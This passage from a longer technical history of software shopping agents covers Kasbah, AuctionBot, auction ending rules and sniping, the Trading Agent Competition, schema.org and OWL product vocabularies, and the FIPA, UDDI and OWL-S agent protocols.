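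The two findings may be compatible, since people can want an agent to use better judgement and still be uneasy about a program that commits them to a purchase for reasons they can't follow. Chavez and colleagues noticed this unease particularly when agents had authority to complete a transaction. Neither experiment put real money at risk, so they provide little evidence of how much authority people would give an agent over their own savings.

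### Why Kasbah needed no shared language

Kasbah's designers knew of KQML, a general-purpose language for messages between agents, but chose not to use it. They had built all the agents themselves, so the agents could call a fixed set of functions in one another's code. Participants also picked goods from a menu, so when one chose "camera" to sell and another chose it to buy, their agents were certain to be trading the same product.

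Chavez and Maes wrote that any agent supporting the right functions could in principle join the marketplace. In practice, an agent from another developer would have lacked several things:

- *A way in.* In the October version, the agents were objects inside a single Java program. There was no published message format for a program running elsewhere.
- *Words for other goods.* An outside agent could not have offered anything that was missing from the menu, or added a condition such as a warranty.
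- *A guaranteed share of the computer's time.* The marketplace waited for each agent to finish its turn, so a slow or selfish program could have held up all the others.
- *Grounds for trusting the other side.* Nothing would have shown whether an agent's stated price was honest or whether its owner would pay. Staff at the transaction centre covered for people who failed to appear, which would be expensive in a real market.

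The researchers planned to fill these gaps with an open protocol, templates for describing new goods, and a way for users to report people who broke their agreements.

The next version, Kasbah@MIT, opened to the university in February 1998 with real goods and real money. It still used only the laboratory's own agents, but owners now described their own goods, and two descriptions of the same item might not match. Smith limited the marketplace to books and music to avoid having to name and classify other goods. Even so, a seller might offer a book by George Orwell while a buyer typed "Orwel". The system therefore treated two titles or names as the same if they were at least 66 per cent alike, a threshold Smith had found by experiment. This test could also confuse "physics" with "psychics", so agents had to check with their owners before going ahead with a match.

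This made the agents less independent than they had been in the 1996 trial. Smith thought arbitrary goods would be much harder still, because two people might describe the same car by entirely different features. So even a single site with a single form can produce heterogeneous data when people fill in the fields in their own words.

Kasbah@MIT attracted 719 members, who created many agents but completed few deals. Smith attributed this to a shortage of items that many people wanted, not to the matching. The marketplace was more like a page of classified advertisements, where most things never sell. It was also slow. With several hundred agents taking turns, two of them could need several minutes to complete a deal. Better data could not have sold items that nobody wanted, but Smith considered the figures inconclusive, and they don't show how many deals better descriptions would have produced.

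### Bidding through the Michigan AuctionBot

Unlike Kasbah, the Michigan AuctionBot, the University of Michigan's auction server, let outside programs connect to it. *An API for Internet Auctions* (O'Malley and Kelly, 1998) describes how a bidding program connected over the Internet and exchanged short text messages with the server. Developers could write the program in any language and run it on any kind of computer, as long as its messages followed the published format.

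O'Malley and Kelly list 22 commands that a program could send to AuctionBot, including ones to submit or withdraw a bid, get the current price, look up an auction's details, ask the server for the time, and set up its own auction. Security was not one of the design goals. Messages were unencrypted, and the server's check on who was bidding would not have stopped a determined attacker. O'Malley and Kelly reasoned that criminals had less to gain from attacking AuctionBot because it settled only the price and handled no payments.

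A common message format let a program bid in any AuctionBot auction, but the program still needed to know what its bid would do, because the server could run many kinds of auction. The server's designers described each kind by a set of parameters. *Rule-Based Specification of Auction Mechanisms*, by Lochner and Wellman, groups these parameters under three activities.

*Handling bids* covers who may bid and which bids the auction accepts. A common rule is that a new bid must beat the current price. *Setting prices*, or clearing, means matching buyers with sellers and deciding what the buyers pay. *Revealing information* covers what bidders learn while the auction is open, such as the price they have to beat. The designers also had to specify when each activity happened. Some auctions match bids as soon as they arrive, and others match them at regular intervals.

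Suppose a buyer bids £60 for a camera, and a seller then offers one for £50. The buyer pays £60 if the auction uses the earlier price, £55 if it splits the difference, and £50 if it uses the later price. The bid and the message that carries it are the same in each case. An agent that always bids its owner's full limit will get the lowest available price under the third rule and the highest under the first.

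### Fixed and extended closing times

A difference in one rule changed how people bid on eBay and Amazon. Around 2000, both sites ran auctions with proxy bidding. The proxy raised a bid only as far as necessary, so the winner paid slightly more than the second-highest bidder's maximum. An eBay auction closed at a fixed time, while an Amazon auction stayed open past its scheduled end if anyone bid in the last ten minutes, and closed only after ten minutes without a bid.

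eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave the rest to the proxy. This would be sound advice if all bids were secret until the end. A bidder's own maximum then affects whether they win but not what they pay, so they have nothing to gain by bidding higher or lower. But eBay showed the current price throughout the auction, and rivals could respond to it.

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend up to $100 on an antique coin. Its only rival is willing to pay $110, but has bid $40 so far and will bid more only if someone outbids them. The minimum bid increase is $1.

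| When the agent bids $100 | eBay: fixed close | Amazon: extended close |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before the end | The rival responds and wins for about $101 | The rival responds and wins for about $101 |
| Five seconds before the scheduled end | The rival has no time to respond, and the agent wins for $41 | The auction stays open for ten more minutes, and the rival responds and wins for about $101 |

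On eBay, the agent gets the coin for less than half its limit by bidding at the last moment, or *sniping*. On Amazon, sniping gains nothing and risks the bid arriving too late. Waiting to respond works for the rival on Amazon but loses it the coin on eBay.

Ockenfels and Roth (2002), in *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions*, give two further reasons to snipe. If two determined bidders both wait until the last moment, one bid may not get through, and the other bidder then wins cheaply at the seller's expense. An expert may also want to bid late because other bidders could infer from an early bid that an antique is genuine. They cite an auction whose only bid came five seconds before the end, from the email address of a historical museum in Niagara Falls.

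People also bid late for reasons other than strategy, such as procrastination. These reasons should apply about equally on both sites, so comparing the sites can help separate them from strategic late bidding. Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, studied 480 auctions with 2,279 bidders. The auctions were split equally between the two sites and, within each site, between computers and antiques. On eBay, the last bid came in the closing minutes in 40 per cent of the computer auctions and 59 per cent of the antiques auctions. On Amazon, only 28 of the 240 auctions received any bid in the ten minutes before the scheduled end. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned what worked on each site.

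The sites also differed in other ways. For example, eBay had about ten times as many computer listings, and people chose which site to use. To control for these differences, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran experiments, reported in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*. They found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

Most late bidders on eBay placed their bids by hand, which meant being online when the auction closed. This created a market for sniping tools. Some, such as BidMaster 2000, ran on the bidder's own computer, while eSnipe was a web service. The owner chose a maximum and how many seconds before the end to bid, and the tool placed the bid. The tool needed very little intelligence, but its bid had to arrive in time. In September 2000, 4.5 per cent of eSnipe's late bids failed. People missed the close too.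 Of 73 successful late bidders in a survey, 86 per cent had at least once started to place a bid and found that the auction closed before it arrived.

eSnipe's founder sold the service in an eBay auction that lasted ten days. Nobody bid until the last day. In the final minute the price rose from $25,300 to $35,877.77, and the winning bid arrived 14 seconds before the close.

A sniping tool built for eBay would have failed on Amazon even if both sites had supplied their data in the same format. A field called "end time" would have meant the moment when bidding stopped on eBay, but the earliest moment when it could stop on Amazon. Shared definitions, with separate fields for the scheduled end and the extension, could resolve this difference in meaning and keep a program from giving up on an auction that was still open. But the program would also need a different plan for when to bid.

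### The Trading Agent Competition

In July 2000 the University of Michigan invited other developers to test their plans against one another in the Trading Agent Competition, held at a conference in Boston. Each team's program acted as a travel agent for several imaginary clients and had to compete with the other programs to buy them flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets.

*Automated Negotiation from Declarative Contract Descriptions*, by Reeves, Wellman and Grosof, describes a market that sold three kinds of goods in three different ways. A fixed seller offered flights at prices that fluctuated at random. Hotel rooms went to the highest bidders in auctions with rising prices. Agents could both buy and sell entertainment tickets, much as traders do on a stock exchange. With four days to choose from, there were 8 auctions for flights, 8 for hotel rooms and 12 for tickets.

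An agent earned 1,000 points for each client with a complete trip, less 100 for each day's deviation from the preferred dates, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. It earned nothing for a client whose trip was incomplete. Its score was the total for its clients minus what it had spent. The agent could not treat each auction separately, because if it bought a client's flights early and then lost the bidding for a room, it had paid for flights that earned no points. If it waited until it had secured the room, the flights might have become more expensive.

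Peter Wurman, one of the competition's organisers, said in the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* (2000) that the game was hard because conditions changed with what the other agents did. The organisers had removed most of the other difficulties. All the programs used AuctionBot's message format, the rules were public in advance, and a flight on a given day was the same product for everyone. The laboratory also supplied simple agents for teams to improve.

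The competition shows that separately built agents could trade with one another without a general theory of what goods are or what offers mean. They needed a common interface, a fixed catalogue and known rules, and one organiser could provide all three. The competition is weaker evidence about commerce between independent businesses, where nobody has the authority to impose a catalogue. Its teams also wanted to take part, and none of its hotels could refuse to sell to a program.

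### Auction rules that programs can read

Programmers in the competition could read the rules and write their agents to suit them. An agent that found an unfamiliar auction on its own would need the rules in a form it could process. Reeves and colleagues developed such a form in 2001 for ContractBot, a system that turned an unfinished contract into a set of auctions.

ContractBot's rules could build on one another. They defined an Amazon-style auction, for instance, as an eBay-style auction except that it closed after 600 seconds without a bid, and an eBay-style auction as a special case of the standard auction with rising prices. From a few facts of this kind, the system filled in 27 parameters for each auction and set it up on AuctionBot.

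The system could also decide which auctions to hold, based on what buyers and sellers said they would trade. But AuctionBot could negotiate only price and quantity, so ContractBot had to create a separate auction for every combination of the other features. A product that came in regular and deluxe versions needed two auctions, and a buyer who wanted just one, in either version, risked winning both. In the travel game, selling flights, hotel and entertainment as a single package would have required 392 auctions.

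Parameters also became unwieldy as auctions grew more varied. In a "survival auction", the lowest bidder drops out at the end of each round until one is left. Describing this with parameters would probably have required a special one just for survival auctions. Lochner and Wellman therefore designed a small language in 2004 that combined parameters with rules about when things happen. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the closing rules for a week-long auction on eBay and on Amazon would look like this:

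```
eBay:    when (time >= auctionStartTime + 604800) {close}

Amazon:  when (time >= auctionStartTime + 604800
               and time >= lastBidTime + 600) {close}
```

The numbers are in seconds. The second rule closes the auction only when a week has passed and nobody has bid for ten minutes.

Lochner and Wellman mention that trading agents could read such descriptions and adapt their behaviour, but their main purpose was to make auctions easier to run, and they used the language to set up the three auction types in the travel competition. Reeves and colleagues likewise left writing agents for ContractBot's auctions to future work. They expected this to be difficult because an agent would have to bid well under a vast range of rules.

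A program may read that an auction closes after ten minutes without a bid and still not conclude that sniping is pointless there. A programmer can supply that conclusion in advance for each familiar type of auction, but then the agent is again handcrafted, for types of auction instead of individual sites. *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents* (Duffy and Ünver, 2007) explored an alternative by simulating populations of artificial bidders that adjusted their strategies over repeated auctions. It used the simulations to explain why people bid late when the closing time is fixed but not when late bids extend it. If an agent learned this way in real auctions, its mistakes would cost its owner money.

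## Shared vocabularies for products and offers

Unlike the programs in the Trading Agent Competition, independent shops have no organiser to give them a common catalogue. The designers of the Semantic Web wanted each shop to publish its data as simple statements in its own terms, and someone to add statements connecting those terms to those used by other shops. The main languages for this are RDF, RDF Schema and OWL.

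### The camera in RDF

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, expresses information as *triples*, each with a subject, a property and a value, as in "this offer, price, 480". The subject and the property are normally *URIs*, identifiers that look like web addresses and refer to the same thing wherever they appear. The value can be another URI or a plain number, date or piece of text. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) uses the newer term IRI, which also covers identifiers in other alphabets.

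Here are the three camera offers from the earlier example, slightly simplified. The prefix `shopA:` stands for the start of a web address belonging to Shop A.

```
shopA:offer   shopA:item         maker:camera
shopA:offer   shopA:price        480
shopA:offer   shopA:guarantee    24

shopB:offer   shopB:item         maker:camera
shopB:offer   shopB:netPrice     395
shopB:offer   shopB:warranty     24

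shopC:offer   shopC:item         maker:camera
shopC:offer   shopC:highestBid   390
shopC:offer   shopC:guarantee    30
```

Shops A and B use "guarantee" for their cover against faults, given in months, while Shop C uses it for the number of days in which a buyer can ask for a refund. A program that matched the word would rank Shop C's guarantee as the longest. With URIs, `shopA:guarantee` and `shopC:guarantee` are different properties, and a program has no basis for comparing them unless someone connects them.

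W3C explains that RDF can be embedded in an HTML page or written as JSON, and that the resulting triples are the same. In the JSON version, called JSON-LD, a shop can keep its own field names and add a *context*, a table that maps each name to a URI. This resolves differences in format and many differences in structure, but neither the URI nor RDF specifies what the URI stands for.

RDF Schema is a language for describing the terms themselves. It can define classes, such as offers or cameras, and arrange classes and properties in hierarchies. It can also give a property a *domain*, the class of things that have it. If the domain of `shopB:warranty` is the class of offers, a program can infer that anything with a `shopB:warranty` is an offer. The domain does not serve as a check for errors, so if Shop B's programmer attached the warranty to the shop's home page by mistake, the program would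 infer that the home page was an offer.

### From warranty to guarantee

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, extends this with more precise relations between terms. One of them connects the two shops' cover against faults:

```
shopA:guarantee   owl:equivalentProperty   shopB:warranty
```

From this statement and Shop B's triple `shopB:offer shopB:warranty 24`, a program can derive a new triple:

```
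shopB:offer   shopA:guarantee   24
```

An agent that knows only Shop A's vocabulary and is looking for a guarantee of at least 24 months will now also find Shop B's offer. Nobody has to rewrite the agent. Either shop, or a third party that had read both shops' terms, could publish the connecting statement.

But a statement that two properties are equivalent has to be true. The vocabulary of GS1, the organisation behind barcode numbers, has one property for a manufacturer's warranty and another for a warranty that comes with an offer. Suppose the manufacturer backs Shop A's guarantee, while only Shop B backs its own warranty. If Shop B closes, its customers may lose their cover, so the two properties are not equivalent. It would be safer to declare both as subproperties of a more general one, such as "cover against faults". The agent would still find both offers and could tell which kind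 of cover each had.

No statement of this kind can reconcile the shops' prices. If someone declared `shopA:price` equivalent to `shopB:netPrice`, the agent would infer that Shop B's camera cost £395 including tax and delivery, when the full price is £483. OWL does not calculate the full price from the net price, so a program has to do it, using the right tax rate and delivery charge. A shared vocabulary can at least show that the calculation is necessary. For example, schema.org has a property called *valueAddedTaxIncluded*, which specifies whether a price includes VAT, though the agent still has to find the rate.

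### Product numbers and categories

All three shops in the example used the same URI for the camera. In practice, the most useful shared identifier is the Global Trade Item Number, or *GTIN*, the number under a barcode. It has 8, 12, 13 or 14 digits, and Google's *Use the GTIN [gtin]* lists familiar types of GTIN, such as the UPC in North America, the EAN in Europe and the ISBN for books.

The last digit is a check on the others. Multiplying the digits of the invented number 501234567890 alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives 90. The check digit brings the total up to a multiple of ten, so here it is 0 and the full GTIN is 5012345678900. Changing any single digit makes the total wrong, so a program can catch that kind of typing error, but not a valid number that a shop enters for the wrong camera.

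A GTIN identifies a product but not the terms of sale. A second-hand camera can come in a box that still shows its original GTIN. Multipacks have their own GTINs, but a shop that adds a bag and a memory card to the camera may list the bundle under the camera's GTIN. Schema.org's *ProductCollection* type can specify exactly which products a bundle contains and in what quantities. An agent could use this to identify the bag, but not to work out what it is worth to the agent's owner.

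Shops also use identifiers that are less helpful for comparing products. According to schema.org's reference page *Product*, a SKU, or stock keeping unit, is specific to the merchant, so two shops will usually have different SKUs for the same camera. A manufacturer's part number is the same everywhere, but a program also needs to know the manufacturer to identify the product.

Classifications group products by kind. In UNSPSC, the United Nations Standard Products and Services Code, each further pair of digits narrows the category. Code 45 covers printing, photographic and audiovisual equipment, 4512 photographic and video equipment, 451215 cameras, and 45121504 digital cameras. A company can use these codes to see how much it spends on cameras, but they don't distinguish one digital camera from another. The industrial classification eCl@ss also has four levels, and adds standard lists of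 properties for its categories, so two suppliers can describe the same kind of part under the same headings. Neither scheme covers a shop's prices or what it promises buyers.

Many shops have their own categories, and schema.org lets them enter these as ordinary text. In 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's instructions for marking up products now explained how to give both the merchant's category and Google's. This lets a shop keep the category that suits its customers while giving Google one it can compare across shops.

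### GoodRelations and schema.org

Martin Hepp created GoodRelations, an e-commerce vocabulary for describing the commercial side of a sale. It separates the product from the *offer*, which is a particular seller's proposal to provide it on particular terms. A camera has a weight and a manufacturer, while an offer to sell it has a price, a delivery charge and a warranty. If two shops recorded the price as a property of the camera, an agent that merged their data would get one camera with two prices. GoodRelations left the detailed features of each kind of product to other vocabularies.

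Schema.org, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011 and Yandex soon joined, covers far more than shopping. It later took in much of GoodRelations. Shop B could use it to describe its offer in JSON-LD like this:

```
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Example camera",
  "gtin": "5012345678900",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "itemCondition": "https://schema.org/NewCondition",
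    "priceSpecification": {
      "@type": "UnitPriceSpecification",
      "price": 395.00,
      "priceCurrency": "GBP",
      "valueAddedTaxIncluded": false
    },
    "warranty": {
      "@type": "WarrantyPromise",
      "durationOfWarranty": {
        "@type": "QuantitativeValue",
        "value": 24,
        "unitCode": "MON"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An agent that knows schema.org needs no separate rule for Shop B's "24-month warranty". The page *WarrantyPromise* defines the term as the duration and scope of the services a customer gets free if the product is defective. Shop A could use the same term for its guarantee, but Shop C would have to describe its 30-day refund as a returns policy.

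Schema.org lets shops omit almost anything and often gives them several places to put the same fact. The condition of an item, for example, can go on either the product or the offer. If one shop marks its product record for a camera "used" and another marks its own "new", an agent that merges the records because they have the same GTIN will record the camera as both used and new. The markup also doesn't describe the steps of an order in enough detail for an agent new to the shop to complete one. OWL-S and the Universal Commerce Protocol address this in different ways.

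### How many sites use schema.org

Web Data Commons, a project based on the public web archive Common Crawl, has measured structured data since 2010, when it found some on 5.7 per cent of pages. In the October 2024 crawl, 51.25 per cent of 2.4 billion pages had structured data, as did 16.5 million of the 37.4 million websites covered (Brinkmann, 2025). The number of sites that marked up products rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million.

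Google began to release monthly counts from its own crawl in June 2026, according to schema.org's *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026). Google publishes the counts as ranges instead of exact figures. The table combines the ranges reported in PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) with those on schema.org's pages for individual terms, including *itemCondition*, *gtin* and *warrantyPromise*. The counts in the table date from May to August 2026.

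| What the markup describes | Schema.org term | Web domains |
|---|---|---|
| Product and offer | Product, Offer | 1 million to 10 million |
| Price | price | 1 million to 10 million |
| New, used or refurbished | itemCondition | 1 million to 10 million |
| Shared product number | gtin | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Shipping terms | OfferShippingDetails | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Returns policy | MerchantReturnPolicy | 100,000 to 1 million |
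| Contents of a bundle | ProductCollection | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Warranty (older term) | warrantyPromise | under 1,000 |

Schema.org has replaced `warrantyPromise` with `warranty`, so more sites may describe warranties than the table suggests. Similarly, some shops may still use older properties, such as `gtin13`, that `gtin` generalises.

Even so, the identifier that shops most often include is the SKU, which can't be used to compare offers between shops because it means nothing outside the shop that assigned it. Brinkmann found that the share of product sites giving a SKU rose from 21 to 60 per cent in five years, reaching about 2 million sites. The `gtin` property appears on at most a million domains in Google's counts. A shop may not gain from including a GTIN that makes its camera easy to match with a rival's cheaper one, but the gap may instead exist because every shop has its own stock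 numbers, while many goods have no GTIN.

The counts measure how many sites use a term. *About Usage Statistics*, schema.org's guide to the data, explains that a site using a term on one page counts the same as a site using it on a hundred. The counts leave out sites that block crawlers with a robots.txt file, and these may include some of the shops least willing to deal with programs.

Much of this markup exists because search engines reward it. PPC Land notes that Google added the shipping and returns types as requirements for enhanced Shopping listings, and that WordPress and its plugins generate much structured data without the publisher deliberately choosing it. Shops adopted a common vocabulary once doing so was easy and might bring in customers.

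Shadbolt and colleagues had expected agents to flourish once standards were well established. By 2017, more than half a million sites were using the standard to describe basic facts such as price, yet Kirrane still considered the vision of web agents unrealised in 2021. This suggests that shared terms for basic facts were not enough. It is weaker evidence about what agents could have done if shops had also described warranties and delivery terms.

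Selvam and Kejriwal (2020), in *On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons*, describe the free product data as a golden opportunity for researchers and small companies. A small company could use the data to include products from shops it had never contacted, but it would need fresher prices than an archive that is updated only occasionally can provide.

### The cost of building an ontology

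In *The Semantic Web Revisited*, Shadbolt and colleagues argued that building and maintaining a vocabulary need not take much work per user. They assumed that the number of engineers needed grows as the logarithm of the number of users, and that building time grows as the square of the number of engineers. They called these assumptions naive but reasonable for a basic model.

Suppose the number of engineers is log₁₀ N, where N is the number of users, and one engineer would need one 40-hour week. "Effort" could mean the time from start to finish or the total labour, which is that time multiplied by the number of engineers. The table shows both.

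| Users | Engineers | Building time | Building time per user | Total labour | Labour per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 weeks | 96 minutes | 8 weeks | 3.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 | 16 weeks | 3.8 minutes | 64 weeks | 15 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 36 weeks | 5.2 seconds | 216 weeks | 31 seconds |

A different starting figure would change all the times in proportion. Increasing the number of users from a hundred to a million divides building time per user by about 1,100 and labour per user by about 370.

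The result depends heavily on the logarithm. Suppose the number of engineers instead grew as the square root of the number of users, again starting from two engineers for a hundred users. A million users would then need 200 engineers. Building time per user would stay at 96 minutes, but labour per user would rise from 3.2 to 320 hours.

The logarithm is plausible if new users can reuse existing terms, as another shop can with "price". It is less plausible if they sell different things, because somebody then has to define terms for carpets, concert tickets and used tractors. According to PPC Land, 12 of Schema.org's 958 types appear on more than 10 million domains each, while 485 appear on fewer than 1,000. The effort of defining "organization" is therefore spread over millions of sites, but the effort of defining a specialised term may be spread over only a few hundred.

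The model also leaves out the work of using the vocabulary. If each shop spent eight hours connecting its database to the shared terms, that would far exceed the 31 seconds of labour per user, however many shops joined. Software can reduce this work too, since one plugin can add markup to thousands of shops. But a plugin can export only what the shop has recorded. If Shop B's database doesn't record whether the shop or the manufacturer is responsible for the warranty, someone still has to find out.

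### Deep and shallow ontologies

The effort an ontology requires also depends on how much it expresses. Shadbolt and colleagues distinguished shallow ontologies, which use a few stable terms to organise large amounts of data, from deep ones, which model a subject in detail. Their example of a shallow ontology was banking, with terms such as "customer" and "overdraft". They associated deep ontologies with fields such as medicine, where experts put a lot of work into defining concepts.

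Most of what schema.org provides for shops is shallow. Its `isAccessoryOrSparePartFor` property lets a seller state that a certain lens is for a certain camera, but someone has to enter each pair. A deeper ontology could define lens mounts and which cameras accept them, so that an agent could infer that a lens would fit a buyer's camera even if no seller had mentioned it. Photography experts would have to build this ontology and update it as manufacturers changed their designs.

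Usage of schema.org's medical terms suggests that it is difficult to get sites to adopt detailed vocabulary. Types such as MedicalCondition appear on 10,000 to 100,000 domains, but PPC Land found that most of the detailed medical properties appear on fewer than 1,000. The low numbers partly reflect the size of the field, since there are fewer medical sites than shops. But many sites that name a medical condition evidently don't describe it in the available detail.

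### Connecting different vocabularies

Shops can use different vocabularies if someone can work out how the terms correspond. Working this out is called *ontology matching*. A matching program compares two vocabularies and looks for pairs of terms that mean the same thing, or where one is more general than the other.

A program can start by comparing the names of terms, perhaps using a dictionary of synonyms to connect "guarantee" with "warranty". It can also compare how the terms relate to others, since both belong to an offer and have a duration. Finally, it can compare the data. If Shops A and B sell a hundred of the same products, and A's guarantee is as long as B's warranty for 97 of them, the terms probably correspond. The program might still miss that one comes from the manufacturer and the other from the shop.

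Some terms are easy to match across vocabularies because they refer to the same outside standard. Schema.org declares its `gtin` property equivalent to properties in the vocabularies of GS1 and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UN/ECE), and all three vocabularies use the same numbers. Conditions such as "used" are harder to match. Schema.org has separate values for damaged and used goods, but Google's *Condition [condition]* maps both to "used". Google also applies "used" to products whose original packaging has been opened. An owner who would accept an opened box but not a cracked lens cannot tell the two apart from Google's value, and no program can recover the difference by translating that value back into schema.org's terms.

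The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative tests programs that match ontologies every year. Its usual measure is the F-measure, F = 2PR/(P + R), where P is *precision*, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and R is *recall*, the share of correct matches that the program finds. In the 2023 anatomy test, which connects terms for mouse and human body parts, the best program scored about 0.94, and matching only identical names scored about 0.77. The best programs have scored lower, around 0.7, in a test that uses ontologies about organising conferences, written by different people.

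The conference test is probably closer to the situation of independent shops, though neither test is about shopping. A program could score 0.7 by finding 13 of 20 correct matches and adding 4 wrong ones. That would save a person a lot of work connecting two catalogues. But if an agent spends money without anyone checking, a single wrong match between a net price and a full price could make it choose the wrong shop. Language models can also match terms and products.

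### Doubts about markup

The ShopBot paper expressed doubt that any markup language could be both expressive and universally adopted. RDF's designers had an answer, which was that nobody needs to adopt the whole language. Shops can share a few common terms and define others for themselves. Usage figures support both views. Millions of sites share the terms for products and prices, but 3,779 of schema.org's 4,587 properties appear on fewer than 1,000 domains each.

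Schema.org also has a property, `additionalProperty`, for any feature that lacks its own term. One shop could use it to enter "shutter life: 200,000" and another "rated actuations: 200K". Both would be valid markup, but an agent would again have to work out whether the two phrases meant the same thing.

The writer Cory Doctorow argued in his essay *Metacrap* (2001) that even with a perfect vocabulary, people would lie, be lazy and make mistakes when they described their own goods. He cited eBay sellers who had listed "Plam Pilots", even though buyers searching for Palm Pilots would not find their listings. He also argued that no scheme of categories is neutral, because the maker of an economical washing machine would want energy use at the top of the hierarchy, and the maker of a large, showy one would not.

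Even experts make mistakes with markup. The *Product* page on schema.org shows the same microwave oven first in ordinary HTML and then with markup added. The price is $55.00 in the first version and $1,000.00 in the second, apparently to demonstrate how to mark up a thousands separator. An RDF program can reject "forty" where a whole number belongs, but that kind of check would not catch this error, because both prices are valid.

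A search engine can discourage some false markup by comparing it with the page that shoppers see and refusing to display offers that don't match. This works for a false price on a product page, but less well for a charge that appears only at checkout or a fault that the seller never mentions. Schema.org has a property for a product's drawbacks, `negativeNotes`, but according to its documentation, sellers may rarely use it because product descriptions tend to emphasise the positive. Independent reviewers can also publish statements about a product, but then the agent needs to know who made each one. RDF can group triples under a name, but according to W3C, it has no standard way to convey that the name identifies their source.

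Omissions are a particular problem for an agent with strict instructions. In RDF and OWL, a missing statement means the fact is unknown, not that it is false. If Shop D's markup doesn't include a warranty, the shop may still offer one. An agent that must find two years' cover can either skip every shop whose markup doesn't include it, and miss some good offers, or read those shops' terms itself. Because so little warranty markup is in use, the agent would face this choice at most shops.

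Meanings also change. The usual remedy is to add a new term and keep the old one, marked as replaced, as schema.org did with `warrantyPromise`. Agents then have to understand both, because many shops will not update their pages. This remedy depends on someone noticing the change. If Shop B stops covering labour under its 24-month warranty and covers only parts, it may not think to update its markup. The statement linking `shopB:warranty` to `shopA:guarantee` will then be false, and the agent will still treat the two offers as equally good.

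## How agents find a service and agree on the steps of a deal

A program that can read Shop B's markup can find the camera's price but not how to order it, and it must already have found Shop B. In the earlier example, Shop B required a product code and an account key in one message and the order in another. Somebody has to give the program these details for every shop it uses. A *protocol* avoids this repetition by setting agreed message formats, and rules for the sequence of messages, that let separately built programs deal with each other.

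### KQML and FIPA

Researchers were designing protocols for agents before many online shops existed. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came from a research programme that the US Department of Defense funded in the early 1990s. It separates the content of a message from its purpose, such as asking, telling or advertising. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed a similar language and added standard conversations.

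One of these conversations, the contract net, suits shopping. A buyer's agent starts by sending several sellers a call for proposals, or `cfp`. Slightly simplified, the message to Shop B might look like this:

```
(cfp
  :sender           buyer-agent
  :receiver         shopB-agent
  :protocol         fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id  camera-17
  :reply-by         18:00
  :ontology         camera-sales
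  :content          "deliver 1 camera to London, cover >= 24 months")
```

Shop B's agent can reply with `refuse`, or with `propose` and a price of £483. At six o'clock the buyer's agent compares the proposals and sends `accept-proposal` to the seller with the best offer and `reject-proposal` to the rest. The chosen seller's agent replies with `inform` when it has delivered the camera, or `failure` if it can't. An agent that cannot interpret a message replies `not-understood`.

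A program that had never dealt with Shop B could follow this conversation, because the steps are the same with every seller. It could not interpret the content without knowing the `camera-sales` ontology, which FIPA left to others to write. FIPA also defined its message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent should send `inform` only if it believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too. A shop cannot check what another company's program believes, so this definition would not help much in a dispute.

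Researchers were the main users of FIPA's standards, often through JADE, a free toolkit that follows them. Online shops did not adopt FIPA's language. In 2005 FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society.

### Web services and the UDDI registry

Around 2000, businesses began to adopt a different set of standards, called web services. SOAP defines an envelope for messages written in XML, a text notation for structured data. WSDL describes the operations a service offers, the data each one takes and returns, and where to send the messages. UDDI is a registry where businesses list themselves and their services. A programmer could find a supplier in UDDI, download its WSDL file and generate much of the code for exchanging messages with it.

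These standards still assumed a "programmer in the loop" who hardcoded the connections, as Paolucci, Sycara and Kawamura wrote in *Delivering Semantic Web Services*. A WSDL file could specify that an operation takes a product code and returns a decimal number, but not whether the number is a price with or without tax. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* that two identical XML descriptions can mean very different things in different contexts.

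A UDDI entry gave a business's name, address and services, and could include codes from an industry classification. This was enough to look for camera retailers in Ohio, but not to find out which vendors ship outside the US, because an entry had no standard place for that information. A vendor could mention overseas shipping in its description or define its own attribute for it, but a search would find only the vendors that had recorded it in the expected way.

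IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran the public UDDI registry until January 2006, when they closed it and described it as a successful test of the specification. Companies continued to use UDDI internally, where a manager can require every department to list its services. A public registry relies on businesses that update their entries voluntarily and have little reason to if few customers search it.

### Matching a request with a service

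Some researchers wanted a registry that could handle queries like the one about shipping, so they used a *middle agent*, a broker that matches a request with services that can meet it. Sellers' agents send it descriptions of what they provide, and buyers' agents send descriptions of what they need.

The middle agent needs both descriptions in a language it can reason about. One such language was DAML-S, which became OWL-S once OWL was available. In OWL-S, the approach that Martin, Paolucci and colleagues present in *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, a description has three parts:

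- The *profile* states what the service does, so that others can search for it.
- The *process model* sets out the steps of using it, with their order and conditions.
- The *grounding* links each step to actual messages, usually through a WSDL file.

Paolucci and colleagues use a bookseller to explain the profile. The service takes a title and an author as inputs, and its output is a confirmation of the order. A valid credit card is a precondition. The effects are that the card is charged and the book goes to the buyer. A profile can also give a geographic radius, so that a request for Chinese food in Pittsburgh does not go to a restaurant in Shanghai. The same field could show which vendors ship outside the US.

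Buyers and sellers will rarely describe a service in the same terms, so the researchers' matching program graded how closely two descriptions matched. It used an ontology that classed sedans, station wagons and SUVs as cars, and cars and buses as vehicles.

| Buyer wants | Seller advertises | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | Sedan | Exact | The terms are the same |
| Sedan | Car | Exact | Sedans are directly below cars, and the program assumes that a seller of cars offers every kind |
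| Sedan | Vehicle | Plug-in | The seller may have sedans, but "vehicle" is too broad to be sure |
| Car | Sedan | Subsumes | The seller can meet only part of the request |
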